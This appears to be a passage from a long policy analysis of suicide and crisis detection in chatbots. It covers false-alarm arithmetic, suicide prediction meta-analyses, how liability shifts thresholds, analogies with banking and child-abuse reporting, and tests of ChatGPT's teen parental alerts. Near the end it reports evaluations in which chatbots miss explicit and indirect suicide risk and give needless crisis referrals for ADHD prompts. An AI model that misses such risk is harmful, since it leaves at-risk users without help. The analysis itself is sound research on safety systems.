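Even this match is imperfect. OpenAI's 0.05% includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, whereas most of the crisis messages in Verily's test were explicit, so the filter might miss a larger share of the messages OpenAI counts. The filter also flags other kinds of crisis, such as abuse. The base rate for any crisis must be higher than the rate for suicide alone, and PPV would be higher too if every kind counted as a true positive.

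A low false positive rate per message can still affect a large share of users, because people send many messages. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of messages from users who never show any sign of danger, and its errors were independent, the chance that it flagged none of a user's 100 messages would be 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. The other 55% of these users would get at least one false alarm.

This would make PPV per user very low. Among 100,000 users, about 55,000 would get at least one false alarm, while at most 150 would really show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if the filter caught all 150, they would make up only about 0.3% of the users it flagged.

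Real errors aren't independent, because they depend on what a person writes about and how. Anthropic has a classifier on Claude.ai that displays a banner with crisis resources, and the company designed it to flag fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. A novelist working on such a scene might see the banner every evening for a month, while someone who uses Claude for spreadsheets might never see it. (These banners are false alarms only if the target is the user's state of mind.)

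Memory can also link errors across conversations. Since May, OpenAI has described using "safety summaries," short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. One mistaken note could cause the same error in several later conversations.

The number of people who get a false alarm depends on whether the alarms cluster on the same users. Suppose 100,000 unaffected users send 100 messages each. At 0.8% per message, the filter raises 80,000 false alarms either way. If the alarms are spread independently, about 55,000 people get at least one. If they are concentrated on as few people as possible, only 800 people are affected, and each gets 100. The actual number is somewhere in between, and no published figure for a chatbot seems to show where. California's annual count won't show it either, because it covers notices rather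 than people.

### Predicting what someone will do

So far the detector has only had to recognize an expression of suicidal thinking on the screen. Predicting a death is a different task, because the death hasn't happened yet and may depend on an argument next week or on whether there are pills in the house.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a study in which more than 80,000 people answered a depression questionnaire that asked how often they had thought of being dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next four years, about 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no such thoughts died by suicide, compared with about 10 in 3,000 of those who had them nearly every day. Even among people with near-daily thoughts, 99.7% did not die by suicide in that time. A detector that recognized near-daily suicidal thoughts perfectly would therefore have a positive predictive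 value of 100% for the thoughts and 0.3% for suicide within four years.

Models that combine many risk factors do better, but most of their alarms are still false. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models from 86 papers, covering about 20 million people and 107,000 suicides. The models ranged from clinicians' own judgment to machine learning. Pooled sensitivity was 44% and specificity 84%. In the 36 cohort studies, which follow a group of people and see who dies, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 2.8%, so about 34 of every 35 people rated high-risk did not die by suicide during the study.

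Results varied widely between studies, so 2.8% is a poor guide to any particular clinic. It is also probably too high for new patients, because researchers tested these models on the same people they had used to build them. Machine learning looked stronger than the other methods, with an odds ratio of 11.6 compared with 4.7 for clinical judgment, but the difference between types of model was not statistically significant. Corke and colleagues thought it might become significant with more machine-learning studies.

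Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In the cohort studies, the models flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, so about 16 in 17 people flagged for suicide did not die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

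Some of the studies in the review report much higher PPVs, usually because of how the researchers chose their sample. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with and without the outcome to include, so they set the base rate themselves. One Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Of its 218 participants, 45% had made an attempt, and the PPV was 84%. An American study of 3.6 million records from mental health visits had a PPV of 0.3% for suicide within 90 days. The American model was better by likelihood ratio, at 11.0 against 6.2. Almost all of the gap in PPV comes from the base rate, as it did in the Verily test.

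Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than their pooled results, would perform in different groups over a year. Its PPV for suicide would be 0.1% in the general population and 17% among people who had recently left hospital after self-harm. For repeated self-harm in the latter group, its PPV would be 66%. Because the model is the same in all three cases, these differences suggest that an operator would gain more from knowing who its users are than from modestly improving its software.

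### Shorter horizons

Those predictions mostly cover months or years, but a clinician deciding whether to admit a patient, or an operator deciding whether to call someone's mother, wants to know about the next few hours or days. Predicting over a shorter period lowers PPV because fewer people die in a week than in a year, which makes the base rate lower.

Teismann and colleagues modeled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the groups at highest risk of suicide. They took published suicide rates for different periods after discharge and applied the same sensitivity (56%) and specificity (79%), from an earlier meta-analysis, to each period.

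| Period after discharge | Share who die by suicide | PPV | False alarms per correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | 1.28% | About 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | 0.74% | About 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | 0.45% | About 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | 0.15% | About 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | 0.02% | About 4,600 |

Nobody observed these ratios. The last row is especially rough because no daily suicide rate was available, so Teismann and colleagues used the rate for the first week. Some of the worsening also comes from how false alarms are defined, since a patient who dies three months after discharge counts as a false alarm at one week but a correct prediction at one year.

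The more serious weakness is that the model keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed. The studies behind those figures followed patients for about five years on average, and the signs that predict death over five years may differ from those that predict it within a day. A message saying that the writer has the pills in his hand is presumably a much stronger sign of risk tonight than of risk next year. A detector that caught such signs could have a far higher likelihood ratio over a day than the model assumes. But at a base rate of 0.008%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 12,500 for even half the alarms to be true. The Verily filter's was about 124 for the much easier task of recognizing a crisis in messages written for the test.

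Adam's Law is triggered by a "credible and imminent" threat. Requiring imminence shortens the time horizon, which lowers the base rate, but requiring credibility means stronger evidence is needed, which should raise the likelihood ratio. Whether PPV is higher or lower than under the bill's earlier "substantial risk" standard depends on which effect is larger. The law also covers self-harm and suicide threats that don't end in death, which are much more common than suicides, so the ratios in the table would be too pessimistic for it.

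### The "double whammy"

*The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) gives two reasons to expect little help from better models. The first is that a good model is hard to build when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of people without a certain risk factor have the outcome, the factor doubles the risk, and 10% of people have the factor. A study would need more than 14,000 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. A common rule of thumb also calls for at least ten cases of the outcome for every factor a model considers, but the paper cites one study that examined 2,978 factors with only 222 suicide events and another that examined 272 factors with 33.

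More data would help, but a chatbot company usually doesn't learn which of its users later attempted suicide. It can collect messages from hundreds of millions of people, far more than any hospital treats, and still have very few known outcomes from which to build a model.

The other reason remains however much data there is. At a base rate of 1%, a model needs a likelihood ratio of 11 for a PPV of 10%, 33 for a PPV of 25%, and 99 for a PPV of 50%. The pooled ratios in Spittal and colleagues' review ran from 6.5 to 9.9. Fanshawe and Fazel make the same point with relative risk, which is the risk among people the model flags divided by the risk among people it doesn't:

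Relative risk = (PPV − sensitivity × p) ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity)]

For a model to have a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 1%, the people it flags would have to be 246 times as likely to die by suicide as everyone else. In the study of 80,000 people, near-daily suicidal thoughts multiplied the risk by ten.

Fanshawe and Fazel would use risk models, but only alongside clinical judgment. A patient whose estimated risk rises from 1% to between 5% and 10% is still very unlikely to die by suicide. But the model can help a clinician identify causes that treatment could change, such as the patient having stopped taking medication, and the higher estimate can be a reason to draw up a safety plan, which takes few resources.

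Spittal and colleagues are much less willing to use these models. They argue that hospitals should assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare, because sorting patients by risk sends intensive services largely to the wrong people and labels most future cases as low risk. Teismann and colleagues add that patients labeled low risk often get little help, and they cite English clinical guidelines against using risk categories to decide who gets treatment.

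Much of this disagreement is about what happens to patients after the model classifies them. If a high score gives one patient a hospital bed that another then can't have, Spittal and colleagues seem right that a PPV of 6% is too low. A safety plan or a crisis-line notice in a chat window takes nothing away from other people, so a low PPV matters less for these, at least as long as the operator doesn't treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a user is safe.

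## How legal liability moves the threshold

How low a PPV can fall before an action stops being worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of danger is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

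p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. At that threshold, an operator should act even when a user is 98% likely to be fine.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply a fuller version of this rule to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. They measure the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They put it at 95% for a missed cancer, 5% for an unneeded operation and 15% for a cancer that doctors catch, since some patients do badly even with treatment. Catching a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points. This reduction replaces C_FN in the rule, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

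The threshold that produces the fewest errors in their data is much higher, at 31%. Per 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer, it leads to about 49 missed cancers and 89 false alarms. The 6% threshold leads to about 8 missed cancers and 230 false alarms. It produces 100 more errors, but with these weights for the two kinds of error, they do less than half as much harm overall.

The rule works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, so that about one in 100 people with an estimated risk of 1% are in danger. A classifier's raw score usually isn't such a probability. PPV is normally higher than the threshold, because the threshold is the lowest risk at which the operator acts, while PPV is an average over everyone flagged.

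### When a PPV below 1% is good enough

A mild action can be justified even when the PPV is very low. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) simulated American adults who have a primary care doctor to find how accurate a suicide model must be for the care it triggers to cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained, their limit for cost-effectiveness.

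In the simulation, each flagged patient had a short extra appointment, which cost $76, and then got one of two treatments. A few follow-up phone calls cost $96 and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. With specificity at 95%, the calls were worth the money if the PPV was at least 0.8% for attempts or 0.07% for deaths. At the threshold for deaths, doctors would flag about 1,400 people for each one who would die by suicide. Therapy needed a PPV of at least 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths.

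Therapy cost about six times as much per flagged patient as the calls, including the appointment, but the required PPV only doubled because therapy also prevented nearly three times as many attempts. A mild action therefore has to be effective as well as cheap to justify a low threshold, and one that helped nobody wouldn't be worth taking at any PPV. A crisis-line notice costs almost nothing to display, but an operator can't decide how often to display it from cost alone.

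Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already act on similar odds elsewhere. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, use the Ross figures against critics who dismiss suicide models because of their low PPVs. They argue that a model can be worth using for one action and not for another, but accept that many false alarms could lead to alarm fatigue.

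The figures are uncertain because the estimates of how well the calls and therapy work come mostly from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues had no data on how well either works for people flagged by software. If the calls worked half as well, the required PPV for attempts would double to 1.6%. The model also leaves out harms such as stigma, for lack of data, and counts only the money and time spent on a false alarm. This omission seems to matter little for an unneeded phone call from a nurse, but more for an unneeded visit from the police.

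### Whose costs count

The formula includes harm to everyone, but an operator mostly considers harm to itself. Suppose again that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator bears all the harm from a miss but only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, with the rest falling on users and their families, its own threshold is 0.1 ÷ 100.1, or about 0.1%.

If 1,000 users each have a 0.5% chance of being in danger, five would be expected to be in danger and 995 not. Alerting someone about all of them does 995 units of harm through false alarms and prevents 500 units of harm from misses, so sending no alerts would be better. But the operator bears only 99.5 units of the false-alarm harm, so it sends all 1,000 alerts.

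An operator almost never bears all the harm from a miss. If a company's chatbot fails to flag a suicidal teenager who then dies, the company may lose a lawsuit, but the death of a child is a harm to the family. The operator's threshold depends on how much of the harm from misses and from false positives falls on the operator itself.

| Share of false-alarm cost the operator bears | Share of miss cost the operator bears | Operator's threshold |
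|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1% |
| A tenth | All | 0.1% |
| A tenth | A tenth | 1% |
| A tenth | A hundredth | 9% |

Only the ratio between the two shares matters. Without liability, an operator might bear almost none of the cost of a death, so its threshold could easily be far too high. This is a good reason to impose liability, and up to a point, more liability brings the operator's threshold closer to the level best for everybody.

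### The argument that mandates cause over-triggering

People who expect mandates to cause too many alarms think liability pushes operators to set their thresholds far too low. They argue that courts and regulators punish misses but not false alarms, and that raising an alarm burdens the operator very little. An operator in this position would keep lowering its threshold, since each extra alarm might save it from a lawsuit.

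The argument also depends on the usually unstated premise that the threshold wasn't too high to begin with. If it was, a mandate that doubles the number of alarms might be an improvement.

Companies do get sued for failing to report threats. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, and the company banned the account but didn't tell the police (Van Dort, *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026). In February 2026, the same person allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province sued later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces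 lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

The case concerns violence against others, not suicide, and the claims are unproven. But it suggests that an operator can face large claims for failing to raise an alarm, whether or not a statute required one, in addition to statutory penalties such as California's $1,000 per violation. It also suggests that a company may run the greatest risk when it flags someone and takes no further action. A company that never scanned its users' messages would be harder to accuse of consciously deciding not to raise an alarm. But a company with a duty to detect has to look, so passing every flag on may start to seem like the safest policy.

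However, most misses probably never cost the operator anything, because somebody has to find the conversation, connect it with what happened and be willing to sue. An operator that expected one miss in 100 to lead to a lawsuit would put the average cost of a miss at a hundredth of the cost of a lawsuit.

The New York and California statutes don't punish false alarms, and lawyers have noticed. In *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, Levi, McTigue and Slawe discuss the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They suggest that, given possible lawsuits, companies may want to show this notice even if they believe many users don't need it. The reasoning applies just as well to crisis referrals, which their advice doesn't address.

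False alarms can drive users away even when the law doesn't penalize them. A user who keeps getting a hotline number in the middle of a story may switch to another chatbot, and a user who hears that the company calls the police may stop using chatbots for anything personal. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation in the Tumbler Ridge suits that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, concern for the company's image outweighed the risk of a miss, which is the opposite of what the over-triggering argument predicts.

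Sending an automatic notice takes almost no work, but human review takes staff time. A filter like Verily's would raise about 7.6 million flags a week on ChatGPT. At five minutes per flag (an invented figure), reviewing them would take nearly 16,000 full-time staff. An operator with a small review team has to set its threshold high enough for the team to keep up, even if its lawyers would prefer a lower one.

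The argument is therefore fairly strong for notices but much weaker for anything that requires a person, and it could easily be wrong for police reports.

### What OpenAI prefers when it is unsure

When OpenAI launched alerts for parents in September 2025, it acknowledged that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

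This fits the over-triggering argument, but anyone who thinks missing a suicidal teenager is much worse than causing an awkward conversation at home would reach the same position using the formula. The statement came about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 243, so the law's duties can't have produced it directly, though the prospect of laws and lawsuits may have. The statement also doesn't show how low the threshold is. A small team of trained people reviews each case before an alert goes out, the company contacts parents only if there are signs of "acute distress," and parents can opt out.

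OpenAI was much more reluctant to contact the police. It banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not refer it to them, explaining in a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon that the account had shown no "credible and imminent planning," its threshold for a referral at the time. A higher threshold for the police than for parents makes sense if a mistaken police visit does more harm. The company has since made its police threshold "more flexible," according to Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. It says it made the change several months before announcing it, on the advice of mental health and law enforcement experts, so the September lawsuits can't be the reason.

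### Banks that cry wolf

Chatbot mandates are too new to show how operators respond to liability, but banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when a government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an innocent customer.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and get a signal, either high (suspicious) or low, that is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report, but the report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects laundering. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report.

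An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the fine matters. Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 31% after a high signal and 2.7% after a low one. Monitoring costs the bank $100, filing a report costs another $100, and the government investigates 10% of unreported transactions.

- If the fine is below about $15,750, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all.
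- If the fine is between $15,750 and $37,000, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants.
- If the fine is above $37,000, the bank reports everything, because the expected fine for keeping quiet about a low signal (2.7% × 10% × the fine) is now more than the $100 it costs to file.

When a bank reports every transaction, which Takáts calls "crying wolf," the government learns no more than if it had received no reports. It catches no more launderers than if the bank had never looked, and the bank still has to pay for the monitoring and paperwork.

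Whether fines can produce selective reports depends on the cost of filing. If a report cost $20 instead of $100, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $7,400, but it would take a fine of $13,150 to make it monitor, so no fine would produce selective reports. For this reason Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, as well as lowering fines and giving banks with good records a period without fines.

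American data from the time fit the model. Fines rose steeply, and reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. The US agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing," in which banks report transactions whether or not they find them suspicious. But these data cover one country over a few years, and the fall in prosecutions doesn't show that the reports had become less useful, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 11, 2001.

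Evidence from Italy is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. They concluded that false positives had probably increased. They also concluded that misses had decreased, but they inferred this from their theoretical model rather than observing it.

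Both studies could be right. In Takáts's model, higher fines improve reports up to a limit, so banks that had been too lax would file better reports under more pressure. The model is hard to refute because almost any result fits it unless the limit is known, and nobody knows the limit for a chatbot law.

### Wider duties to report child abuse

Pennsylvania expanded its duty to report child abuse after Jerry Sandusky, a football coach at Penn State University, was convicted of sexually abusing boys. From the end of 2014, it required many more people to report suspected abuse, broadened the definition of abuse, and raised the maximum penalty for not reporting to ten years in prison.

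ProPublica and NBC News found that nearly 200,000 children were reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect in the five years after the change, 72% more than in the five years before. Caseworkers dismissed the allegations for about nine in ten of these children. They substantiated the allegations, meaning they found that abuse or neglect had probably occurred, for about 6,000 more children than in the earlier five years.

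The share of extra reports that caseworkers confirmed is a better measure of the new law than the share of all reports they confirmed. A rise of 72% to 200,000 means about 84,000 extra children, or about 14 additional investigations for each additional confirmed case. By the formula, that is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about 13 times as bad as investigating an innocent family. State Representative Todd Stephens, who helped lead the reforms, defended them by pointing to the 6,000 children. His defense seems reasonable if investigators helped those children, though a substantiated finding doesn't show that they did.

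More children were investigated for sexual abuse, the reason for the reform, but the number of confirmed victims did not increase. The number investigated rose from 29,766 to 42,366, while the number of confirmed victims went from 10,410 to 10,399.

Fear of punishment seems to have prompted some of the reports. Haven Evans, who worked at the state hotline in 2015, said that many callers admitted they were reporting because of the new penalties and "just wanted to, for lack of a better word, cover their butt." Early that year, about four in ten callers hung up after waiting too long, so some defensive calls may have kept serious ones from getting through, a harm that doesn't fall on the people who report just to be safe.

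But Pennsylvania changed the penalties, the definition and the list of reporters together, soon after a scandal that probably made everyone more alert. The figures can't show how much of the increase came from the penalties.

Comparisons between states show less dramatic differences. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (2017) compared states that require every adult to report with states that require only certain professions to, using data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. The rates of total and confirmed reports didn't differ between the two groups, but a given report was less likely to be confirmed where everyone had to report, especially if it came from a nonprofessional. ProPublica says the study showed that universal duties led to more unfounded reports, which is a stronger claim than the study's abstract supports.

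Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) found no overall relationship in 2019 between three reporting policies, including universal duties, and the chance that caseworkers would substantiate a report. Child Trends takes this as evidence that the policies don't make reports more accurate. The policies also didn't make reports noticeably less accurate, though the over-triggering argument predicts that they would. Both studies compare states that differ in many other ways, and caseworkers may fail to substantiate a true report because they lack evidence.

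Legal duties may also influence individuals less than expected. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared how much suspicion pediatricians need before considering a report in the United States, which has mandatory reporting, and Germany, which doesn't. They concluded that doctors' inconsistencies influenced reporting more than legislation did.

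### Over-removal under Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) is closer to a chatbot mandate because it gave the duty to technology companies. It required large social networks to handle complaints about illegal posts and remove those posts quickly, with fines of up to €50 million for systemic failure. Critics predicted that the networks would delete lawful posts to avoid fines.

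In the first official figures, for January to June 2018, Facebook acted on 362 of 1,704 reported items (21%) and YouTube on 58,297 of 241,827 (24%), according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Twitter acted on about 11%. These rates don't look like mass deletion. The Counter Extremism Project concluded that the law had not forced platforms into a "take down, ask later" approach, though it was unsure whether the law had done much to prevent hate speech.

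These rates are weak evidence for or against over-removal, because they don't show how many of the removed posts were legal. If nearly all the complaints concerned lawful posts, a 21% removal rate would be far too high. HIIG reports that members of the governing parties saw no sign of over-removal in the figures, and that opinions on this depended largely on who was asked.

The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* tracked which comments later disappeared from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels, 20 in each country. Reason (2024) reports deletion rates of 4.53% in Germany, 3.18% in France and 0.83% in Sweden. The researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that only a small share of the deleted comments were illegal.

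Most deleted comments would be legal even in a country without any such law, because platforms also delete spam and insults under their own rules, and page owners and users delete comments too. A high share of legal comments among those deleted is therefore weak evidence that the law causes over-removal. The gap between Germany and Sweden hints more strongly at an effect of the law, but three countries are too few to separate that effect from differences in how people argue online.

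### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot operators face almost the same lopsided penalties as banks and Pennsylvania teachers. All three can get into legal trouble for failing to flag a risk, but seldom for flagging one. An operator may also respond more consistently than teachers or pediatricians do, because it can move the threshold for every user overnight by changing one number.

The harm from crying wolf applies only to some actions. Bank reports become less useful as their number grows because investigators have to choose among them. A crisis-line notice goes only to the user, so unnecessary notices don't make it harder for other users to read theirs, though a user who has dismissed twenty may ignore the next one. Alerts to human reviewers are much more like bank reports, and so are calls to emergency contacts if the same person gets several.

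A chatbot user sees the notice and can leave, whereas banks generally keep their reports secret from the customer. Chatbot operators therefore have a commercial reason to limit false alarms that banks mostly lack. This could also lead them to set the threshold too high and miss real risks, particularly if their most frequent users get the most notices.

The biggest difference is that someone checks the alarms afterwards in banking and child protection, but nobody does this for crisis-line notices. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and caseworkers substantiate or dismiss reports, which is how ProPublica could compare extra reports with extra confirmed cases. If California's count of referrals doubles from one year to the next, operators may have lowered their thresholds for fear of lawsuits, gained users, or had a larger share of suicidal users.

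## When the trigger does not fire

Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the conversations a detector flagged, but a missed crisis is never flagged. To find misses, researchers have to create fictional users whose risk they know in advance, or look back at the conversations of people who came to harm.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens with invented users for its report of the same name. The product, launched on August 18, 2026, is a set of settings and classifiers that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July 13 and September 28, about half of them before the launch, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

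To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no chat history, and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. They posed as four invented girls, one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures, such as the suicidal girl's repeated requests for a plan to end her life.

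The testers did get alerts on two accounts that they used for much longer.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A 13-year-old's, linked to a parent | A different 13-year-old's, linked to a parent |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

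Three of the four alerts were about suicide or self-harm, and one was about disordered eating. The two alerts after launch didn't indicate when the conversation had happened, and OpenAI didn't repeat them when the testers kept writing about the same topics.

Four alerts for 792 serious prompts don't show that the system missed 99.5% of crises, because a parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message, and some of the prompts were about conditions the alerts don't cover, such as mania. The results from the new accounts are more worrying, since each account represented a separate crisis and the system missed all of them.

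OpenAI saw a draft and replied that alerts can't go out until about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now warns of a wait of "up to a few hours." A company representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the wait is due to identity checks, which stop a stranger from linking to someone else's child. The representative also said OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

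The testers stood by their findings and answered that some of their accounts had passed the three-hour mark without setting off the trigger. But Common Sense Media doesn't report how many had passed it. If only three had, the test would be much weaker than "more than a dozen" suggests.

### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

The testers infer that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has built up, not on how serious any one message is. This is plausible, since OpenAI already uses notes about earlier warning signs to shape ChatGPT's replies. If they're right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework for a year would be no better protected when she first mentions suicide than a new user would be.

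The evidence also fits other explanations. The new accounts were free and the two that produced alerts were paid, so the groups differed in more than history. The longer tests also gave the system many more chances to fire. If every serious message had the same 0.5% chance of setting off an alert, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no alerts from 15 new accounts with 30 such messages each.

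The dates also fit the theory poorly. The suicide alert after launch came from a test on August 28, three days after that round of testing began. The eating-disorder alert came from a test on September 11, the day after OpenAI turned on alerts for that topic.

Human reviewers check these cases before an alert goes out, so the software may have flagged the new accounts and a reviewer may have decided they looked like tests. In that case, a real teenager's account might have led to an alert.

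It's easy to see why a company might want a history rule anyway. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each have two conversations, and 150 of the teenagers are in danger. Half of those 150 disclose it in both conversations and half in only one. The detector flags 90% of conversations with a disclosure and 1% of those without, and its errors are independent. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Teenagers in danger found, of 150 | False alarms | PPV |
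|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after one flagged conversation | 142 | 1,987 | 7% |
| Alert after two flagged conversations | 61 | 10 | 86% |

In theory, the second rule eliminates nearly all false alarms, because a misread joke is seldom flagged twice. In practice, false alarms would fall by less, since a teenager who writes dark fiction will probably set off the detector again. The rule also misses almost every teenager who discloses only once, and those it does find have to disclose twice before anyone hears about it.

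A history rule could also fail when a user retracts a disclosure. One tester described not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. If the alerts draw on the same memory, which the assessment doesn't establish, a frightened teenager could erase the history the rule depends on with one message.

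The alerts don't cover teenagers who haven't linked a parent, or those who registered as adults, unless OpenAI's age-prediction software moves the latter to the teen version. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and stating that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age in its replies, but the software didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version.

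### Missed referrals in the chat itself

ChatGPT also often failed to refer testers to crisis resources, although a referral justifies a much lower threshold than an alert to parents. Psychiatrists had marked 201 of the testers' mental health prompts as needing a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before launch and 23% after. The share fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression.

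Other kinds of help declined less or became more common. The share of replies that pointed to a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians also thought much of the advice was sound.

Yet ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Lowering the overall threshold would catch more of the depression cases but would not reduce the ADHD referrals. Fixing both problems requires a detector that better distinguishes prompts that need a crisis resource from those that don't.

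The before-and-after figures are less certain than the misses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September for reasons unrelated to the launch, and Common Sense Media didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. The tests also can't show how many false alarms a more sensitive alert system would send to real families.

### Danger that nobody states outright

Unlike the four invented girls, real users often aren't explicit. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots handle teenagers who reveal less. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. Depending on the version, the teenager might answer a question about danger plainly, deflect it, accept help, or push back when the chatbot refuses a request. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots. A second model graded the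 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

One criterion is whether the chatbot recognizes indirect signs of suicide risk when the user never mentions suicide. The chatbots failed it in 225 of 435 cases, or 52%. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first. Failures across all criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the failure rate on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%, so the instruction seems not to help chatbots recognize a risk that a teenager doesn't state.

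The 52% is the failure rate per scenario, not per conversation. A chatbot fails a scenario if it fails any of its roughly nine versions. If failures across the versions were independent, a failure rate of about 8% per conversation would produce the 52%. The versions share much of their text, so the true rate per conversation is probably well above 8%, though likely below 52%.

Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they generate before a reply, which gives a clue to why the misses happen. When clinicians had marked a detail as important, the reasoning in opening turns treated it as a safety concern 69% of the time, mentioned it without connecting it to any risk 30% of the time, and left it out only 1% of the time.

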